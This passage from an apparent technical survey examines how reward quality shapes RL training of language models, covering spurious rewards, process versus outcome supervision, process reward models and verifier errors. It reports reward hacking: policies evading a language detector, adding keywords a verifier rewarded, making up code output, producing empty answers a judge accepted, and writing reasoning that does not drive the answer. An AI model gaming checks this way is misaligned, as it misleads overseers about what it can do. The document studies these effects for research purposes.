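The later checkpoint gained more from both sets of answers. The number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward was the same for both checkpoints, so something about the model being trained must also matter. Mao and colleagues suggest that the later checkpoint already had abilities it rarely used, which training could bring out. Both checkpoints gained more from the later checkpoint's answers, so the answers mattered too.

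The means hide large differences between runs. When the later checkpoint learned from the earlier one's answers, its mean final accuracy was 18.0%, but one run reached 80.0%. The other 15 runs averaged 13.9%, barely above the starting accuracy, so random rewards did not reliably improve the model in this condition.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens and trained a still later checkpoint on them with random rewards. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never rose above 23%. The model had no problem to solve in either case, so it could not have learned the answers to particular questions. The instruction probably triggered a way of working that the model already had, and training then reinforced it.

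Contamination is unlikely to explain every gain from random rewards, because Mao and colleagues saw gains on synthetically generated problems. These results do not refute the evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B recalls answers from MATH-500. Recall and the use of familiar methods are also compatible explanations, because a model can already produce both memorised answers and familiar methods, and training can make either more frequent without any information about which answers are right.

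### Random rewards as a baseline

A rise in the score after RL is therefore not evidence that the reward was good. Shao and colleagues recommend comparing a proposed reward with random and format-only rewards, and testing it on several families of models. Wu and colleagues recommend using uncontaminated benchmarks. The OLMo-2 results are also a reason to repeat the random-reward runs, since a single run could show a rare large gain or miss it.

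The quality of the reward still mattered in some tests. Correct rewards did better than the controls on AIME 2025, on OLMo2 models and on newly generated arithmetic, where inverted rewards did serious harm. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of code on MATH-500 problems first rose, as it did with random rewards, but then fell as the model became more accurate without code. Random rewards are also an extreme case, so their effects do not show how a mostly accurate reward with some errors would affect training.

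A small gain does not prove that the reward is bad either. Mao and colleagues used the same correct rewards to train two OLMo checkpoints that each initially solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. The best run reached 8.5% from one checkpoint and 55% from the other.

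## Experiments that grade reasoning steps as well as final answers

The random-reward experiments judged training signals by the trained models' final answers. Language models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, so an evaluator can grade the steps too. Grading both allows a fuller comparison of two kinds of training signal. *Outcome supervision* uses only whether the model's final answer is right. *Process supervision* also covers the steps, through worked solutions to imitate or a label for each step.

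### Similar answers, different reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two on a language task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. One version started from five worked examples and then learned from those of its own solutions that reached the right answer. The other learned to imitate solutions written by people. Each answered the test problems by majority vote over 96 attempts:

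| Training signal | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step | Range for wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% | 7.9% to 31.7% |
| Human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8% to 18.0% |

In one problem, a baker wants to sell 120 crates of bread in a week but sells 20, 15, 12 and 18, which is 55 crates short. A model trained on final answers subtracted the sales from 120 and got 65 instead of 55. It then treated 65 as the number of crates sold, subtracted that from 120, and got 55. The two mistakes cancelled out, so a check of the final answer would have missed both.

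To measure such errors, two annotators read each of 200 solutions per model that had correct final answers, alongside the problem and a reference solution. They marked the first step that gave incorrect information or that someone would have to undo to solve the problem. The low end of each range counts solutions that both annotators marked as faulty, the high end counts those that at least one did, and the main figure is the average of the two.

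The annotators agreed on 87% of solutions, but they would have agreed on about 80% by chance because most solutions looked sound to most annotators. Training on final answers looks worse at both ends of the range, but the difference at the low end is small enough to be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives moderate evidence of worse reasoning but doesn't establish how much worse it is.

The two versions also began training differently. In a closer comparison, Uesato and colleagues took the model that had imitated human solutions and trained it further on final answers. Wrong answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while the share of right answers with a wrong step hardly changed (11.4% before and 12.1% after).

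### Reward models that learned to check steps

In the same experiments, Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. Surprisingly, its predictions matched the human step labels more often (85%) than the answer labels (77%), even though its training included no step labels.

This is partly because some solutions start well and go wrong later. Their early steps are right but carry the label "wrong answer", which nobody could predict from those steps alone. But the result also held for the last step, when there were no later mistakes to predict. Uesato and colleagues suggest that it was easier for the model to recognise sound steps than to work out the answer. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

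The finding makes the contrast between the two kinds of supervision less clear. When the researchers used such a reward model in RL instead of checking final answers directly, the share of right answers with a wrong step fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. The annotators' ranges overlap here too, but a reward model can apparently learn something about the steps from labels that concern only the answer.

### How sampling can mislabel a step

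Human step labels are expensive, so many developers estimate them from final answers. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe the usual method, Monte Carlo estimation. A language model continues a partial solution eight times from a given step, and the step counts as right if any continuation reaches the right answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that this method removes the human annotator, but the labels still depend on the final answer.

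Like the labels that *PARM* takes from its pipeline's final results, these labels show whether a model can still succeed after a step, not whether the step is right. A continuation may quietly correct a mistake or make a second one that cancels it. Suppose that continuations from a wrong step reach the right answer 10% of the time. The chance that at least one of eight does so is

1 − 0.9⁸ = 57%

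so the wrong step will probably count as right. Now suppose that a step is right but the problem is so hard that only 10% of continuations succeed. This step has a 43% chance of counting as wrong. The procedure has no way to distinguish the two cases.

Requiring more of the eight continuations to succeed would catch more incorrect steps, but it would also reject more correct steps on hard problems. As Zhang and colleagues raised this threshold, the resulting reward models got worse.

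### A ranking that reverses

Zhang and colleagues of Alibaba's Qwen team trained three 7-billion-parameter process reward models, each on labels from a different source: sampled continuations, a larger language model that judged each step, or human annotators. They then tested each model in two ways.

The first test, best-of-8, measured how often the chosen solution had the right final answer, averaged over seven sets of problems. The second was ProcessBench, in which a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so a model that always gives the same verdict scores zero.

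| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The order reverses. A developer who looked only at best-of-8 would have chosen the labels that produced the worst detector of wrong steps.

The best-of-8 gaps are too small to support a ranking on their own. About two-thirds of the one-point difference between first and last place comes from one problem set, Minerva Math. A majority vote over the eight solutions scored 66.2, higher than any of the three reward models. It is safer to conclude that best-of-8 hardly distinguished between reward models that differed by 16 points on ProcessBench.

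The human labels also came from a separate public dataset, PRM800K, with different problems and solutions. This dataset is less than a third the size of the others, which makes its lead on ProcessBench more striking but the comparison less controlled. The other two sources labelled the same 860,000 solutions, and the model judge was 0.6 points behind the other source on best-of-8 but 6.4 points ahead on ProcessBench.

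The advantage of human labels depends on how hard the problems are. On ProcessBench's GSM8K problems, the reward model trained on sampled continuations scored 74.0, compared with 68.2 for the one trained on human labels. On olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, the model trained on continuations scored only 19.8, compared with 44.3 for the other. It also classified only 54% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions as error-free, perhaps because its training data labelled many correct steps on hard problems as wrong.

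### Why best-of-8 missed the difference

One of the three reasons Zhang and colleagues give is that policies often reach right answers through wrong steps. People who checked a sample of right-answer solutions found this more often on harder problems. Best-of-8 counts such a solution as a success. If it is the only one of the eight with the right answer, a reward model that detects the mistake may pick another solution and lose the point, while a model that misses the mistake picks this one and gets the point.

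Many reward models miss wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer. ProcessBench includes 521 such solutions. A reward model trained on human labels found the wrong step in 38% of them, averaged across the benchmark's four problem sets. A model trained on Math-Shepherd, an older public dataset built from sampled continuations, found it in 4%.

Third, some process reward models behave more like answer checkers. The score of a whole solution is usually the product of its step scores or the lowest of them, so one low score can decide the outcome. Four public reward models gave their lowest score to the last step, which normally contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to developers' reliance on best-of-N when tuning these models. The pattern fits that explanation, but training on labels derived from answers could also produce it.

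The best-of-8 ranking can change with how the researchers combine step scores. When they multiplied the scores, the model trained on human labels beat the one trained on Math-Shepherd 64.9 to 64.3. When they used only the last step's score, it lost 64.7 to 65.4. On ProcessBench, the model trained on human labels led 56.5 to 28.9. *SAPO* (2026), which tests verifiers on mathematics and code, also warns that nobody can reliably infer the quality of the steps from the final answer.

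The two tests don't always conflict. Zhang and colleagues then trained a reward model on only the solutions where sampled continuations and the model judge agreed on the location of the error. This model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored 67.6 on best-of-8 and 73.5 on ProcessBench, well above the three earlier models on both. So although the selection score is a poor measure of step checking, better step checking can still improve selection.

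### Wrong steps that pass

In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested this improved reward model on PRMBench, another benchmark of step labels. It still accepted 69.3% of the wrong steps and rejected only 4.3% of the right ones, which gives a J of 0.26. The researchers call this tendency to accept wrong steps overcredit bias.

They attribute it partly to unbalanced training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are right but only 14.2% of complete solutions are, because one wrong step makes a solution wrong even if its other steps are right. A model that learns to label each step separately can therefore do well by favouring the label "right".

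This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on their own filtered data, not on PRM800K. When Agrawal and colleagues used the usual method to train it further on equal numbers of right and wrong steps, its false-positive rate fell by only two percentage points. Process reward models also don't all err in the same direction. GenPRM-7B, which writes out an analysis before judging, accepted 26% of wrong steps but rejected 48% of right ones.

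Agrawal and colleagues argue that false positives do more damage than false negatives, and they prove it for a simple form of best-of-N. Suppose that the reward model passes or fails whole solutions, and the system returns one that passed. If a share p of the policy's solutions are right and no right solution fails, then with many samples the accuracy approaches

p / (p + (1 − p) × FPR)

With the lenient verifier, whose FPR is 70%, only 32% of the solutions that pass are right when p is 25%. More samples can't raise this share, because they add wrong solutions that pass as well as right ones. The strict verifier makes only false negatives, so it has no such ceiling. With 64 samples, at least one right solution passes more than 99% of the time.

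The proof assumes that the verifier's errors are random. If a verifier rejects every correct solution to a particular problem, extra samples don't help. The proof also assumes a fixed policy, so it doesn't show which kind of error is worse in RL, where training changes the policy.

The proposed remedy is to train the reward model on pairs of possible next steps, one right and one wrong, so that it learns to rank the right one higher. Some of the wrong steps come from later in the same solution and are wrong only because they appear too early. On PRMBench, this training cut the false-positive rate from 69.3% to 47.1% but raised the false-negative rate from 4.3% to 12.7%. ProcessBench scores barely changed or fell slightly.

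A small policy that Agrawal and colleagues trained with the new reward model scored 42.5% on GSM8K, compared with 31.2% for a policy trained with the old one. The new policy did slightly worse on two other sets of problems. The improvement in step scores on one benchmark therefore carried over to some tests but not others.

### Learning to check steps without step labels

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) revisits the surprising result from 2022. In the experiment, a model analysed a solution in writing, labelled each step, and then judged whether the whole solution was right. The model earned a reward only if that final judgement was correct, and the step labels never affected the reward directly.

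With 3,200 training solutions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench. It outscored Claude-4.7-Opus (79.3) and GPT-5.4-Instruct (79.4), neither of which had special training for the task, but scored below o1-mini (87.9). Labels that depend on the outcome can therefore be a useful basis for training a model to check steps. Here each label correctly described a whole solution, and the model had to work out for itself how to reach the verdict. Labels from sampled continuations, by contrast, apply to individual steps and may be false.

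Fan and colleagues also work out two conditions under which this should fail. If a model can guess the verdict without examining the steps, the reward doesn't encourage it to learn to check them. If right steps don't reliably lead to success, accurate step checking won't earn much reward. The second condition may explain the smaller gains on agent tasks, where the same model's accuracy at finding the first mistake rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. An evaluator would need step labels to discover either failure, since the reward covers only the verdict.

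### What answer-only rewards teach a policy

Solutions with right answers still often contain wrong steps during training. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) graded the steps in 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B to problems from a training set. Of the 388 solutions with a right answer, half contained at least one wrong step, and 18.2% of all their steps were wrong. In the solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were right.

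Standard GRPO gives every token in a solution the same advantage, so it reinforces wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer and discourages right steps in solutions that don't. Some of this averages out over many solutions, because a useful step appears more often in successful attempts, but a mistake that regularly accompanies right answers does not. The grading was also imperfect, since 18 solutions had a wrong answer but no step marked wrong, which should be impossible if both the grading and the answer key are correct.

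Another question is whether the final answer depends on the written reasoning at all. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, introduced two measures. *Causal importance of reasoning* (CIR) tests how much the model uses its reasoning. The experimenters cut the reasoning off after each token, make the model answer at once, and record the probability it gives to its original answer. Then

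CIR = average difference between the probability after a cut and the probability with the full reasoning

where the difference is a statistical distance called Jensen-Shannon divergence. A CIR near zero means that the model had effectively settled on its answer before it began to reason.

*Sufficiency of reasoning* (SR) tests whether someone else could follow the reasoning to an answer. The experimenters delete the answer from the text and give the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without it. SR is the share of cases in which the second model gives the same answer both times. A low value shows that the reasoning is too vague to follow without the question. A high value is weaker evidence that the reasoning is good, because the measure doesn't require every step to be present or correct.

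Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with answer-only rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a phrase copied from its instructions.

Many of these puzzles may not require written reasoning. Where both measures ended below 0.15, models trained to answer immediately did about as well as models trained to reason, averaging five points higher. Where at least one measure stayed high, models that reasoned scored 18 points higher. A low CIR can therefore mean that the reasoning is unnecessary. This is a problem mainly for someone who reads the reasoning as an explanation of the answer.

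On hard problems from the MATH dataset, everything improved together:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 11% | 56% |
| CIR | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| SR | 0.23 | 0.42 |

Among the puzzles, too, both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

Neither measure shows that the steps are right. One of the MATH problems asks for the area of the region between y = |x| and y = 3 − |x|, which is a square with an area of 4.5. Yu and colleagues print a solution from the trained model that leads clearly to the right answer but wrongly treats the region as a triangle. The triangle has a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, so its area is also 4.5.

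*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) measures the correctness of reasoning directly and reports results more favourable to answer-only rewards. It uses CoT-Pass@K, which counts a success only if at least one of K attempts has both a right answer and right reasoning. Training with answer-only rewards raised this score for every K up to 1,024, and the improvement began early. This is compatible with the puzzle results. In mathematics, sound reasoning is often the easiest way to get a right answer, so rewarding the answer tends to reward the reasoning too. This link is weaker where a model can learn a shortcut.

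### When right answers are enough

Uesato and colleagues accept that wrong steps need not matter to someone who only needs right answers, if a reliable and complete test of the outcome exists. For example, engineers can measure a chip layout's area and power consumption without understanding how a program produced it. Similarly, a developer who wanted only as many right answers as possible from eight attempts would have had no use for any of the three reward models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, because majority voting did better and took less compute.

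The objection doesn't hold when people use the reasoning itself. A student needs a correct explanation, and a reader who can't check an answer may rely on the steps or sources behind it. Sound steps may also help a system decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Uesato and colleagues let their models skip the 30% of problems on which the reward model was least confident. This cut the rate of wrong answers to about a fifth for the model that had imitated human solutions, but only to a third for the one trained on final answers.

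It also fails when a developer reuses a step checker on harder problems, because a checker that is adequate on GSM8K may be poor on Omni-MATH.

Rewarding reasoning steps can also improve final answers. Xie and colleagues compared a method that scores each step with one that applies similar criteria to the whole solution. On AIME 2025, 46.7% of attempts had a right answer and no wrong steps with step scores, compared with 34.5% without them. Step scores also raised average accuracy over six mathematics tests by 3.6 points. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) addresses sudden jumps to a right answer that the preceding steps do not support. Rewarding sound reasoning reduced these jumps by 71% and produced higher accuracy than rewarding only the answer.

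But step rewards have their own errors, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy may exploit a process reward model like any other learned reward. In an experiment in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), a policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge of its reasoning often wrote in an informal, self-questioning style. The researchers suspect that the judge treated this style as a sign of careful thought and rewarded it over factual accuracy. Their alternative was a program that checks the factual claims in each step, but this works only for tasks where such a program exists.

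## Training experiments that isolate the reward

The human step labels in Zhang and colleagues' comparison also came with different problems and solutions. A better-controlled experiment changes only the reward. Experimenters train the same starting model with each reward, keeping the tasks, number of steps and random seeds (numbers that fix the chance elements of a run) the same. They can then attribute any systematic difference between the finished policies to the reward. In a second design, experimenters freeze a learned reward after the run that produced it and train a new policy on it.

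Like the rollout method, both designs evaluate a reward by a policy's behaviour. Their advantage is that each score can be compared with another run's.

### Weak and stronger code tests

MBPP is a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. MBPP+ has about 105 automatically generated tests for each of the same problems. In July 2026, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* used both to measure how errors in a real test suite affect training. The study was *preregistered*, meaning its author fixed the main questions and analyses before the data existed.

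The experiment used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model, on 250 problems for 400 steps. Five runs rewarded the model for passing the original tests, and five matching runs rewarded it for passing the stronger MBPP+ tests. All ten trained models were then scored on 292 new problems using only the stronger kind of test.

The runs with weak tests received 8.37 points more reward during training. On the new problems, the runs with stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74. The preregistered plan set 1.5 points as the largest acceptable loss, so the weak tests met the standard. But training raised scores on the new problems by only about two points, so a loss of about a third of that gain is still within the interval.

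The experiment counted a program as a false positive if it passed the original tests but failed the MBPP+ tests. An audit of all 2,821 rewarded false positives found that 47.57% were verifiably wrong, with a 95% interval from 36% to 61%. In most of the other cases, the MBPP+ tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the problem did not allow, or required an unstated convention. Treating the MBPP+ tests as ground truth would have overstated the original tests' errors about twofold.

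A cheap static audit predicted where the errors would occur. Before training, the author sampled 16 programs per problem from the starting model and calculated what share of those that passed the original tests failed the MBPP+ ones. The rank correlation between this share and the share of false positives among the rewarded programs in training was 0.80. Two other small models gave similar results:

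| Measurement | Main model | Other two models | Status in the main experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between audit and training | 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.70 | Preregistered |
| Extra false positives on problems the audit flagged | 43.8 points | 45.6 and 34.4 points | Preregistered |
| False positives verified as wrong code | 47.6% | 45.4% and 62.8% | Exploratory |

False positives made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs at the start of training and 15.2% at the end, a difference small enough to be chance. Samples from the untrained models contained most of the same characteristic errors, which suggests that the weak tests rewarded mistakes the models already made and did not lead them to new ones. On the problem with the largest recurring error, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the policy had not converged on a single exploit.

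GRPO helps explain this because it gives all the passing programs in a group the same advantage, so correct programs get some of the positive signal unless every passing program is wrong. That happened in 12% to 14% of the groups in which any program passed.

The study covers models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short problems and 400 training steps. A preregistered continuation to 800 steps with two of the models again found no growth in false positives, though it could easily have missed a modest rise in one of them. The evidence on whether weak tests hurt performance on similar new problems is exploratory and inconsistent. On new problems whose original tests were weak, the main model scored 1.6 points higher when trained with the stronger tests, but another model scored 1.4 points lower.

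### Training a new policy on an old reward

In preference-based learning, researchers often train a reward model alongside a policy, regularly collecting new comparisons between short clips of the policy's behaviour. They mostly report how well that policy performs. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, froze the finished reward models and trained new policies on them from scratch. They generated the comparisons from a known true reward, which they also used to score every policy.

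McKinney and colleagues ran one experiment on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons but kept the number of comparisons the same. With more training between rounds, the original policies got better, but new policies trained on the learned rewards got worse. Each setting had ten learned rewards and five new policies for each reward, so a single unlucky run can't explain the pattern. An evaluator who ranked the settings by the original policies' scores would have been wrong about which settings produced better rewards for training new policies.

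The likely cause is the data, though McKinney and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. A well-trained policy mostly produces clips of good running, so the reward model learns little about the transition from bad running to good that a new policy has to go through.

McKinney and colleagues could trace the cause more directly in a small world with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original policies rarely left that room, so the reward model had little data on the outer room and sometimes assigned a very high value to a spot there. Some new policies computed from a single reward model did much better than the original policy, but almost as many earned close to nothing. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the original. The original policies performed about equally well with one reward model or five,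 so their scores did not reflect the improvement in the reward.

The two adversarial rewards in Gleave and colleagues' maze failed in the same way. But all these tasks are simple, and training the original policy for longer did not clearly make the problem worse in the small world. The HalfCheetah result may not carry over to chatbots, because a new chatbot policy starts from a capable language model rather than from random behaviour. A developer who plans to keep the original policy and discard the reward model does not need this test.

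### Random errors

Developers rarely know all the errors in a real reward, so experimenters can start with a reliable verifier, add errors of a chosen kind for training, and use the original verifier for the final test.

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and flipped some of the verdicts at random. As their theory predicts, accuracy rose when J (one minus the two error rates) was positive, stayed level when it was zero, and fell when it was negative. But a positive J did not guarantee full accuracy within their two passes through the data. Gupta and Joshi report that, at a J of 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

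Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, which leaves a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. When half the rewards were reversed, J was zero and training failed. A Llama model collapsed with only 30% reversed, a result that J does not predict.

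MATH-500 may also be a poor test of the reward in this case. When Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for typical reasoning phrases and ignored its answers, the model still scored more than 70%.

The arrangement of random errors matters as well as their rate. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and flipped 10% of the test results in four different patterns. J was 0.8 in all four. The scores below are roughly the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems, at the best point in training:

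| What flipped together | Runs | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no errors) | 4 | 0.900 |
| All results for a whole group of answers | 6 | 0.891 |
| One test's results for a whole group | 2 | 0.893 |
| All results for one answer | 2 | 0.864 |
| Each result separately | 2 | 0.854 |

When 10% of groups are flipped as a whole, every advantage in those groups changes sign, but the other 90% of groups give exactly the right signal. If the verdict on each answer instead has an independent 10% chance of flipping, only 0.9⁸ = 43% of groups of eight contain no error. Independent flips can also increase the spread of rewards within a group, which weakens the signal because GRPO divides by that spread. For a policy that gets 90% of its answers right under a pass-or-fail reward, the formula J/σ gives 62% of the error-free signal with independent flips, compared with 80% on average with whole-group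 flips.

With whole-group flips, the average score late in training stayed within one point of the error-free runs at flip rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. These estimates are uncertain. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge gave a best score of 0.871, compared with 0.704 for a 4-billion-parameter judge. Each result comes from a single run, and the two judges differed in more than their error rates. Still, the smaller judge lowered the score far more than random whole-group flips at 30% did.

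### Wrong labels that match the model's mistakes

Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the errors could partly cancel out over training. If the answer key is wrong, the error is the same every time. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) studied answer keys whose wrong answers came from the model itself.

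The starting labels came from Shao and colleagues' experiments on spurious rewards. All were supposed to be wrong, but at least 16.4% turned out to be right. Some problems had several valid answers, and the checker had also missed equivalent ways of writing an answer. Earlier experiments with these labels had therefore understated the harm from wrong labels.

Zhu and Kang removed the right answers and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems, all with wrong labels. Compared with training on correct labels, accuracy fell by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another mathematics contest. Averaged over the benchmarks, the drop in accuracy grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 with 100%. Five improved versions of the training algorithm did not reliably reduce the drop when half the labels were wrong.

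The average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong labels than with the correct ones. The model already tended to give the same answers as the wrong labels, so it could match them easily. A developer who relied on the training reward would have preferred the wrong labels.

J does not fully explain the outcome. When every label was wrong, the trained model did better than the untrained one if each had a single attempt, and worse if each had several. Accuracy should fall in this case, because the verifier rejects all right answers and accepts some wrong ones, which makes J negative. Rewarding only the answer's format worked about as well as using the wrong labels, or better, so the improvement may have come largely from learning the format. Random whole-number labels also give a negative J, and they reduced accuracy by 6.7 to 27.8 points from the starting level.

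The effect on new problems also depends on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct labels with each model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the labels were wrong. Llama models tended to earn high rewards in training but did less well on new problems.

Zhu and Kang found similar harm from human errors. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models trained on the original labels scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on the corrected ones. All were scored on a test set in which nearly a third of the items had also been corrected. With the uncorrected test set, errors common to training and testing could have hidden some of the loss.

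### False positives that a policy can learn to produce

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* studies verifier errors that depend on features of an answer that the policy can change. The experimenters trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract long decimal numbers. A program could generate unlimited problems with known answers, so they could always compare the faulty verifier with a perfect one. The models answered about 20% of problems correctly before training and about 90% after training with correct rewards.

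False negatives mostly slowed learning, even when they were very common. One verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected almost all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to write answers that the language detector misclassified. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

False positives did more lasting damage. When the verifier also accepted answers close to the right one, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, so learning stalled.

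Other verifiers accepted any answer that contained a certain keyword. Gupta and Joshi report that final accuracy was 64.3% when the keyword was typical of polite openings and 0.6% when it was associated with programming, compared with 85.6% for correct rewards. The policy trained with the polite keyword added the word and otherwise reasoned much as before, while the one trained with the programming keyword wrote code that it could not run and made up the output.

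To explain the difference, the experimenters defined the *conditional advantage* of a feature:

C = average true advantage of the answers that have the feature

where the true advantage comes from a perfect verifier. Take again a group of eight answers with two right, where the advantages are +1.73 for a right answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. If the feature appears in one right answer and two wrong ones, C is (1.73 − 0.58 − 0.58) / 3 = +0.19. If it appears only in wrong answers, C is −0.58. Experiments with many short phrases gave this general pattern:

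| Feature at the start | Positive conditional advantage | Negative conditional advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Accuracy levels off too low | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare | Feature can spread, and accuracy levels off | Feature fades, with little effect |

A verifier with a lower error rate can lead to a worse result. In one test, the experimenters halved the range of near-miss answers that the verifier accepted, keeping only those above the right answer or only those below it. The new verifier made fewer errors at the start, but final accuracy was lower, especially for OLMo. The experimenters suggest that the one-sided range pushed the policy towards consistently high or consistently low answers.

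Using a perfect verifier on one step in ten largely prevented accuracy from levelling off too low, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the feature that the faulty verifier rewarded and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. A policy can therefore get a good final score while still exploiting the faulty verifier.

### The kind of error and its rate

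Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 survey concludes that the kind of error matters more than the error rate, chiefly because a policy can learn to produce some false positives and not others. The survey uses the kind of error to reconcile two papers whose titles seem to contradict each other. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* deals mainly with random flips, and *Noisy Data is Destructive* with fixed labels that follow the model's own mistakes.

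This also fits the weak-tests experiment, in which about 15% of rewarded programs were false positives but that share did not grow. The false positives were different mistakes on particular problems, with no obvious shared feature that the policy could add to every program. The keyword experiments had such a feature, so a verifier that rarely made mistakes at first could end up accepting everything.

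Verifiers used in practice can fail in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a language model judged answers to mathematics problems. Five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the policy settled on empty outputs that the judge accepted. A developer who ran the training only once could easily have missed the flaw.

The error rate still matters among errors of the same kind. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, performance losses grew with the share of wrong labels. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, which used a KL penalty, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending strongly on the model.

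The survey's conclusion is well supported for small models on mathematics and code, but there is little evidence beyond those settings. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few used models above 32 billion parameters. An error is also easier to identify as exploitable after a policy has exploited it. Conditional advantage is one way to predict exploitation, but calculating it requires a trusted verifier and a guess about which feature to measure.

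### When the final score reveals a bad reward

A collapse is easy to see if the final test does not share the reward's errors. A developer who checked the answers correctly would notice that a policy had only 0.6% accuracy at arithmetic. If the faulty verifier also scored the final test, the same policy would look almost perfect.

Levelling off is harder to recognise. The policy that learned the polite opening improved from about 20% to 64.3%, which looks like successful training unless another run shows that the same model can reach 85.6%. The lower scores caused by random errors and wrong labels are also hard to trace to the reward, because a weak starting model or too little training could produce the same scores. The experimenters could identify the reward as the cause only because they had matching runs with a better reward.

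Even a matched comparison can miss a bad reward if the policy does not exploit the reward's errors during the run, as with the MBPP tests, or if most of the gain comes from behavior the model already had, as with the reasoning phrases. Developers also cannot tell from the original policy's score whether a learned reward will work for a new policy, so anyone who plans to reuse the reward has to test it by training a new policy with it.

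Matched runs require a better reward, and a developer who had one for every task would normally train on it. A better reward may be practical only for a sample of tasks or outputs, but that is enough for a static audit. The audit of the MBPP tests needed 16 programs per problem and no training. However, it relied on the MBPP+ tests, and in the main experiment only about half of the rewarded programs that failed those tests were verifiably wrong.

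## Direct audits of reward models, tests and judges

Auditors check a training signal by comparing its verdicts with verdicts they have better reason to trust. Audit methods differ mainly in where the trusted verdicts come from. Auditors can have people label outputs, construct answers they know to be right or wrong, compare a program's behavior with a reference solution's, or script deliberate violations. Reward models give scores instead of verdicts, so auditors also edit an input and see how the score changes.

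### Labelling a sample of outputs

Suppose that a policy answers 200 questions once each and experts label the answers:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Wrong outputs | 16 | 64 | 80 |

The false-negative rate is 12/120 = 0.10 and the false-positive rate is 16/80 = 0.20, so J is 1 − 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.70. The standard error of J is

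√(0.10 × 0.90 / 120 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 80) = 0.052

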